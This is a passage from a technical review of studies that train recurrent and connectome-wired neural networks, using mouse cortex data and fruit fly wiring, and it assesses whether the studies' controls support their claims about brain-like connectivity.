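With d = 6, only about 4.5% of the possible recurrent connections exist. The local networks beat both standard controls by eight points or more, and Khona and colleagues report that they also reached higher final performance. Networks with a very small d performed about as badly as fully connected ones.

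The gain came mainly from sparse connectivity, and locality itself contributed little. Networks with random connections and the same number of inputs per neuron did almost as well as the local ones, and mixtures of local and random connections performed about the same. This is consistent with the faster early learning of Fruengel and Oberlaender's networks.

It may also be an artifact of the same cause, a learning rate too high for large dense networks. At the rate used here, one early step can shift the sum of a neuron's recurrent weights by up to about 2.5 in the large dense network, but by only 0.11 in the local one with d = 6, where each neuron has about 113 inputs. Khona and colleagues tried several strengths for the L1 penalty but did not report separate learning rates for the dense networks.

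### Positions and activity from mouse cortex

Shakiba and colleagues gave neurons real positions rather than placing them on an arbitrary grid or circle. The positions came from MICrONS, a dataset on mouse visual cortex that includes activity recordings and electron-microscope reconstructions of the same cells. They built networks of 70, 160 and 312 neurons, with one artificial neuron for each real excitatory neuron in a small region.

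They used the activity recordings to set the starting weights. Each weight was a random positive number multiplied by two measures of how closely the two real neurons fired together. They then rescaled the matrix so that its largest eigenvalue was 0.95. Networks without these weights started with an orthogonal matrix, a standard choice that keeps the total size of a signal constant.

The real wiring played a smaller part. No network copied its connections, but some versions had a penalty on distance and a second penalty that pushed the network's spread of communicability values toward that of the real wiring.

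The two tasks besides the navigation problem both had a ten-step delay. In one, the network judged which of two directions dominated a noisy signal. In the other, called go/no-go, it remembered which of two stimuli it had seen. The table shows the results with 312 neurons. "Combined" is the penalty on distance and communicability, and "matched" is the penalty on distance plus the match to real wiring.

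| Starting weights | Positions | Penalty | Navigation | Direction | Go/no-go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | L1 | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | Grid | Combined | 62.4% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard | Real | Combined | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| From activity | Real | Combined | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| From activity, permuted | Real | Combined | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |
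| Standard | Real | Matched | 75.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| From activity | Grid | Matched | 96.3% | 86.2% | 92.7% |
| From activity | Real | Matched | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |

Shakiba and colleagues conclude that the starting weights matter most and that real positions give a further benefit. The table supports the first conclusion within this set of networks. Under the matched penalty, changing only the starting weights raised accuracy by 23 points on the first task and by about 38 and 45 points on the others. Real positions helped networks with standard starting weights on the direction and go/no-go tasks. When the starting weights came from activity, results with real positions and with the grid did not differ significantly on any task.

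The advantage of real positions may also come from a difference in scale. Shakiba and colleagues describe rescaling the real coordinates to run from 0 to 1 on each axis, so no distance can exceed √3, or about 1.73. They do not describe rescaling the grid, which had 12 × 13 × 2 positions. If neighbouring positions were one unit apart, distances on the grid reached 16.3, and the same λ penalised the grid networks roughly ten times as hard.

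#### What the starting weights supplied

It is less clear that the benefit came from brain activity. The permuted weights in the fifth row kept the original values but no longer matched the neurons' positions, and they worked just as well. When Shakiba and colleagues instead drew new weights at random from the same distribution, accuracy fell to 65.1% on the navigation task and to chance on the other two.

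These two results are hard to reconcile if the permutation shuffled individual weights, because both controls would then place almost the same values at random. If it only reassigned whole neurons, it kept the pattern among the weights, and the second control suggests that this pattern matters. The results could also differ because the two sets of weights had different scales.

In another experiment, they allowed only positive recurrent weights. All the networks with standard starting weights stayed near chance, while those with starting weights from activity mostly kept their accuracy. The scale of the starting weights is a likely reason here too. The entries of a 312-neuron orthogonal matrix have an average absolute value of about 0.045, and about half are negative. If the negative entries are set to zero, each neuron's weights add up to about 312 × 0.045/2 = 7, so activity could grow sevenfold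 at every step. The weights from activity were already positive, and their largest eigenvalue was 0.95, so activity faded slowly. The large dense networks with fixed signs had similar trouble with their starting weights. Random positive weights with the same largest eigenvalue would be a better control.

The baseline was also weak. A network with 312 neurons should be able to remember one of two stimuli for ten steps, but every network in the study, including the "simple" one, had a penalty with λ = 0.3. The L1 penalty on an orthogonal matrix, summed over all 97,344 recurrent weights, starts at about 1,300, while the task loss for guessing between two answers is about 0.7. A network whose recurrent weights shrink to zero has no memory and would score 50% on any two-choice task that ends in a delay.

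Shakiba and colleagues chose the penalty strength, λ, in pilot experiments and report that moderate changes to it made no qualitative difference. However, they trained all 11 versions with a penalty and used the same λ for each. The study shows that suitable starting weights help a network learn under a heavy penalty, but not that brain data would improve a well-tuned ordinary network.

### A harder memory task

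In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 100 neurons, each standing for one region of the left half of the human brain. Each network saw a pattern of 32 inputs, then three test patterns separated by delays, and had to respond only to the one that matched, a task where guessing gives 33% accuracy. The network without any spatial limits clearly performed best.

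Beyh and colleagues trained 100 networks of each of three types. The first type was unrestricted. In the second, inputs could enter only through visual regions, and outputs could leave only from association regions, which combine information from several senses. The third had the same limits and a spatial term that shaped its recurrent weights according to the real distances between regions.

| Network | Final accuracy | Epochs until accuracy levelled off |
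| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 92.0% | 4,019 |
| Limited inputs and outputs | 74.3% | 21,150 |
| Limited inputs and outputs, plus spatial term | 75.9% | 11,729 |

The task was hard enough to show a loss of accuracy, but most of the 16-point gap between the first and third networks appeared when Beyh and colleagues limited the inputs and outputs, before they added the spatial term. Adding that term left accuracy about the same, given that scores varied by ten points between runs, and cut the learning time almost in half.

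The spatial term also made the networks' activity more like the brain's. Only the third type did better than chance at predicting brain recordings from people doing a different memory task. When Beyh and colleagues scrambled the distances but kept them spatially smooth, the networks still beat chance but predicted the recordings less well. None of the three types combined the spatial term with unrestricted inputs and outputs, so the experiment does not show how much the term alone would help or hurt.

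## Networks wired like the fly brain

A distance penalty encourages brain-like features such as modules and short connections, but training still chooses the individual connections. Some researchers instead copy the connections from an animal's connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of its nervous system and the synapses between them. Anatomists make these maps by tracing neurons through stacks of electron-microscope images. Most learning experiments with connectomes use the fruit fly, whose whole adult brain has been mapped. Networks with fly wiring have learned to classify images, add numbers and steer a simulated body. In several studies, though, a network with shuffled connections did as well or better.

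### From a wiring diagram to a network

Electron microscopy shows which neurons connect and how many synapses each pair shares. Researchers can often predict from the images which chemical a neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The images do not show how strongly each synapse acts or how each neuron responds to its input, so modellers have to assume these values or find them by training.

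They usually treat the connectome as a mask:

W = M ⊙ V

M has a 1 for every connection in the animal and a 0 everywhere else, and V holds the connection strengths. Training never changes M. M is very sparse. One map of a male fly's nervous system has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, a density of about 0.0009, or 153 inputs per neuron on average.

Models differ in what training can change:

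- Some learn a separate strength for every connection.
- Some learn a few hundred parameters, each shared by many connections or neurons.
- Some keep the whole connectome fixed and train only the weights that lead into or out of it. A fixed recurrent network with a trained readout is called a reservoir.

A fixed sparse wiring pattern lowered accuracy in image networks, and a connectome is also a fixed sparse pattern, so the important comparison is between the connectome and a shuffled version of it. Shuffling should matter little in the part of the mushroom body that handles smell, where Kenyon cells get their inputs largely at random, but the wiring in most of the fly's brain is less random.

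The best-known model of this kind was built to predict the activity of real neurons. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used the measured connections among 64 types of cell that help the fly see motion. They trained the unknown properties of neurons and synapses until the network could detect motion in videos, then compared its neurons with real ones. The predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The wiring and the task together therefore determine much of what these neurons do, but the result does not show whether a network with different wiring would learn the task faster.

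### An advantage that disappeared under better controls

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used the software behind that model to test learning directly. The network had 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections but only 734 trainable parameters, plus a small trained readout. Its task was to output the cosine and sine of the angle at which an edge was moving.

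In the original comparison, the control was a random network with the same number of neurons, connections and self-connections. Both networks started from weights already trained on the fly wiring. After five training steps, the loss was 0.514 with the fly wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring. The fly network's average activity was also about a third of the random network's, which would use less energy in a brain.

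The starting weights were adapted to the fly wiring, which put the random network at a disadvantage, so Dhiman started both networks from the same random initialisation. The random network also differed from the fly network in how many connections each neuron had. To match these numbers, Dhiman swapped the targets of pairs of connections. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, a swap makes A connect to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs, but its partners change.

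The table shows how much higher the control's loss and activity were than the fly network's after five steps. A negative number means the control's value was lower.

| Starting weights | Control wiring | Difference in loss | Difference in activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the fly wiring | Random | +0.184 | +1.206 |
| Random | Random | −0.002 | +0.032 |
| Random | Rewired, same connections per neuron | +0.002 | −0.011 |

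The shared random start removed the whole difference in loss and most of the difference in activity. Matching the number of connections per neuron removed the remaining difference in activity. The last row averages five rewired networks with three random starts each, so it does not depend on a single random draw.

These controls account for the original advantage, but they are weak evidence that the fly wiring has no advantage. Dhiman trained for only five or ten steps on a single batch of 12 video clips. If the loss is the usual average over the two outputs, a network that always output zeros would have a loss of 0.5, because cos² + sin² = 1. The networks that started from random weights had a loss of about 0.516 after five steps, so they had probably not begun to tell the directions apart, and a difference in learning could not yet have appeared.

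Dhiman's rewiring also left at least two thirds of each network's connections as they were in the fly, because 250,000 swaps can move at most 500,000 of the 1.5 million connections.

### Four ways to rewire a fly brain

*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) uses longer training, up to 100 epochs, and examines connection length. Its network covers the whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. A model of the fly's eye turns each image into activity in about 8,000 light-sensing neurons. The activity then spreads through the brain in three steps, and a linear readout of the Kenyon cells gives the decision.

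Training adjusts one multiplier per connection, between −1 and 1, that scales the connection's synapse count. It can therefore weaken a connection or reverse its sign but cannot strengthen it beyond what its synapse count allows. Correig-Fraga and colleagues calculate total wire length by adding up the distances between the cell bodies of the two neurons at each synapse. This is a rough measure in an insect, where cell bodies lie at the edge of the brain, away from most synapses.

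Correig-Fraga and colleagues compared the real wiring with four altered versions:

| Version | What changes | Total wire length | Accuracy compared with the real wiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | Each neuron keeps its number of outgoing connections but gets random targets | Much longer | Higher |
| Connection-pruned | The unconstrained version loses connections until its wire length matches the fly's | Same | Higher |
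| Synapse-bin | Synapses move between pairs of neurons that are about equally far apart | Same | Slightly lower |
| Neuron-bin | Each neuron keeps its partners, but their synapse counts change | Same | Slightly lower |

All the versions could tell blue circles from yellow ones almost perfectly, and the real wiring reached 92% even before training, so this task does not help compare them. Telling circles from stars was harder. The real wiring reached 64% accuracy and free rewiring reached 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

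In the third task, the network saw blue and yellow dots and had to choose the colour with more dots. The two colours covered the same total area, so the network could not choose by comparing areas. With the real wiring, accuracy rose from 64% when one colour had 1.5 times as many dots as the other to 85% when it had five times as many. Real flies and people also find larger ratios easier. The versions of the network ranked in the same order as they did for shapes.

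According to the abstract, the fly's wiring is consistently more accurate than the alternatives at matched wiring cost. This holds for the two versions that also keep the fly's distribution of connection lengths, but not for the connection-pruned version, which is more accurate than the fly's wiring with the same total wire length. The pruned version must also have fewer synapses, since its connections are longer on average.

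Correig-Fraga and colleagues defend the fly's design by pointing out that long connections use energy and are hard for a growing brain to guide to their targets. The energy argument is weaker against the pruned version, which has no more wire in total than the fly's network. The difficulty of growing long connections could still explain why a fly does not have such wiring.

The long connections probably helped because they spread information quickly. In the unconstrained and pruned versions, nearly all neurons were active by the second step, while activity in the real wiring moved more gradually from the eye into the rest of the brain. With only three steps before the decision, a shortcut to the Kenyon cells helps a lot. More steps would give the real wiring more time to combine the relevant signals.

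Correig-Fraga and colleagues generated only one network of each altered type. Their evidence that the real wiring outperforms similar wiring therefore depends on small differences between it and two shuffled networks, and another shuffle might have scored differently.

### Addition and a 100-word language

The strongest evidence in favour of fly wiring comes from two tasks that flies don't perform. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used the male nervous system with 25.6 million connections and trained one weight for each. They ignored the synapse counts and signs, so only the pattern of connections came from the fly. Their rewired controls kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, as Dhiman's did, but they made five swaps per connection, which left only about 0.6% of the original connections.

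The first task was to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. The network trained on 3,584 sums and was tested on 792 others. Sums that differed only in order, such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38, were always in the same group, so the network could not pass by learning that order does not matter. The network with fly wiring averaged 92.8% over four runs, compared with 67.9% over eight runs on three rewired networks. The fly network's four scores were 97.2%, 96.0%, 99.1% and 78.8%, all above the best rewired score of 72.5%.

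For the language task, Cho and colleagues fed signals into the network through the neurons that serve as leg sensory neurons in the fly. A scene might be strong pressure on the right middle leg, followed by weak movement on the right front leg. The network learned to describe scenes in simple English with a 100-word vocabulary. In the test, it received a scene, the same scene in reverse order, and a description of each. It passed only if both correct pairings scored higher than both wrong ones, which would happen by chance one time in six.

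The table gives the share of test items that each network passed. The placements differ in which neurons receive the words and which give the answer.

| Placement | Fly wiring | Average of four rewired networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 71.4% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 57.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 46.1% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 44.7% |

Cho and colleagues developed their training settings at placement 1, which may be why the advantage is largest there. It remained between 12 and 16 points at the other placements. They also trained 20 rewired networks at placement 1, and none scored higher than the fly-wired network. If the fly's wiring were another random draw, it would come first among the 21 networks about 5% of the time. The 20 rewired networks' scores ranged from 37.0% to 58.9%, so a single shuffled network, as used by Correig-Fraga and colleagues, is a poor basis for comparison.

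Cho and colleagues also tested a dense 5,058-neuron network with as many weights as the fly network. It passed only 8.7% of the items, below the chance level. A network that ignored the scene would give tied scores and fail, so the dense network had learned little about the order of events. It used the same optimiser settings as the fly network, and better settings might have helped it, so the result is weak evidence about dense networks in general.

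The comparison with rewired networks is more careful and avoids the problems that Dhiman found. All the networks started from random weights and trained until they stopped improving or reached a fixed limit on training. The starting weights were scaled so that the squared inputs to each neuron added up to about 1 regardless of its partners, so neither wiring began with stronger connections. The two studies' results differ partly because Cho and colleagues trained millions of separate weights for much longer and shuffled the controls much more thoroughly.

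#### What the rewiring destroyed

In the fly, 29.9% of connections are matched by one from the receiving neuron back to the sending one, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired networks. Two-way connections can keep activity going after the input stops, which could help a network remember the first of two events. They would be less useful for addition, where the input stayed on for all 64 steps.

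The rewired networks had shorter routes from the senses to the output, averaging 1.4 connections instead of the fly wiring's 2.6. Shorter routes seem to have helped the rewired brains in the study by Correig-Fraga and colleagues, but here the networks had many more steps in which to carry the signal, and the fly wiring did better.

Cho and colleagues suggest controls that preserve two-way connections or communities of neurons, to find out which feature matters. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) describes a control of the first kind, which swaps one-way connections and two-way pairs separately so that the number of two-way pairs does not change. Other rewired networks in the study keep the number of connections between groups of neurons, grouped by the leg they serve or the stem cell they descend from.

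### Fixed connectomes with a trained readout

Reservoirs need much less training because their internal connections never change. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a network from the connectome of a fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, and trained only the input and output weights. The network reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97% and 52% for a control with the same number of trained weights.

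The control was a feedforward network with a fixed random middle layer, so it lacked both the fly network's wiring and its repeated steps. Yu and colleagues did not test a rewired version of the larval network. They enlarged the network up to fivefold by adding neurons whose random connections matched only the overall statistics of the sensory, internal and output groups. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising, which suggests that more neurons helped even without a precise copy of the fly's wiring.

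They also reported that a model containing the connectome solved about 60% of chess puzzles after training on 10,000 games, nearly ten times the score of transformers trained on the same number. But a trained network in front of the connectome analysed the board first. The connectome's contribution is unknown because there was no version that replaced it with something else.

In *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction*, Costi, Hadjiivanov and colleagues (2025) trained reservoirs to predict the path of a small object moving under the gravity of the Earth and the Moon. They compared reservoirs wired like groups of 50 to 1,500 well-connected fly neurons with random reservoirs of the same size and density, but did not match the number of connections per neuron.

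Whether the fly reservoir did better than random ones depended on the penalty on large readout weights. When the penalty was weak, random reservoirs overfitted more, fitting the training data better but doing worse on new data. When the penalty was strong enough to prevent overfitting, the fly reservoir with its original weights had the highest error in almost every condition. Shuffling the weights among the fly's connections had the same effect as randomising the connections, so the benefit depended on which connections had which weights.

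#### A hidden difference in strength

Reservoir studies usually rescale each network so that its spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, has a fixed value. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can distort a comparison of wirings. If a real network has a spectral radius of 10 and its shuffled version has 5, rescaling both to 0.95 multiplies the real weights by 0.095 and the shuffled weights by 0.19. The shuffled network's weights are then twice as strong as the real network's.

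Churchland and colleagues tested a network based on the 297 neurons of a roundworm under 96 combinations of settings. Shuffling the worm's connections, its weights or both improved the network's memory for past inputs and gave it a richer range of responses. Performance with the real wiring varied less across settings. The shuffled networks also started with a smaller spectral radius, so rescaling made their weights stronger. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the wiring from the effect of this extra strength.

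Costi and colleagues rescaled their networks in the same way, and in an example they show, their fly reservoir had a narrower range of activity than the random one. The fly reservoir may therefore resist overfitting partly because its responses are weaker, which would also fit its higher error under a strong penalty.

Fly reservoirs do seem to be more robust than random ones. *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (2026) reports that, across eight cognitive tasks, they kept their performance better when neurons were lost or the strength of the weights changed. Cho and colleagues describe the raw performance of the two in that study as generally comparable. The study attributes the fly networks' robustness to their unusually high number of neurons that connect to themselves. If that is right, an engineer could make a random network more robust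 by adding self-connections, without copying a brain.

### Steering a body

Controlling a simulated fly is a more natural test of fly wiring than playing chess or doing arithmetic. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller whose connection strengths are taken from synapse counts and stay fixed. Training adjusted a set of numbers for each neuron, a small network shared by all the neurons, and the layers that connect the brain to the body. The controller first learned to imitate an existing one and then improved by trial and error. It could make the simulated fly walk, turn and fly.

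Jin and colleagues measured how many degrees the walking fly's body pointed away from the correct direction. Their rewired network keeps each neuron's number of connections but gives every connection the same strength, so the fair comparison is with a version of the fly network that also has equal strengths, which they report separately. The first two columns are for walking straight at 2 and 3 centimetres per second, and the last two are for turning at 3 centimetres per second.

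| Network | Straight, slower | Straight, faster | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly wiring, synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, equal strengths | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, equal strengths | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Dense feedforward network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

On the sharp turn, the fly network's advantage over the rewired network shrinks from 5.3 degrees to 2.6 when the connection strengths are equal. On the other tests, most of the advantage remains. The pattern of connections therefore helped, and the synapse counts helped mainly with the hardest movement. The fly network needs more memory and more computation per step than the dense one.

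Rewiring does far more damage when no training follows it. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a simulated fly with the real wiring reached an average of 30.25 of 32 odour sources. A rewired fly that kept each neuron's sign and number of connections reached 5.80, and a random walk reached 2.20. The rewired fly's mushroom body was almost silent, so the smell signal hardly got through. This is good evidence that much of the behaviour comes from the wiring itself. The gap does not measure how well each wiring learns, because a rewired network that could adjust its weights might recover, as rewired networks did in the other studies.

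Results are mixed for the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Yad (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, summarises an earlier experiment that trained a network of 434 neurons from this circuit for 2,000 updates. When the network had to hold a direction in memory, the real wiring had a median error of 1.7 degrees. It beat 29 of 30 random networks, but only 24 of 30 that kept the real circuit's number of connections per neuron. A randomly drawn network of this matched kind would do at least as well as the real wiring about 23% of the time.

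Two-way connections, which might explain the results of Cho and colleagues, were not especially important in this circuit. Moving 10% of the connections, all one-way, raised the error to 13.4 degrees, while moving the same number of two-way connections left it at 2.0 degrees. Later analysis traced this difference to changes in the total strength of the pathways between groups of cells. When the network had to update its direction as the fly turned, the real wiring did only slightly better than ignoring the turns, with an error of 55.2 degrees instead of 65.6. All 30 rewired networks with matched connection numbers did better than the real wiring.
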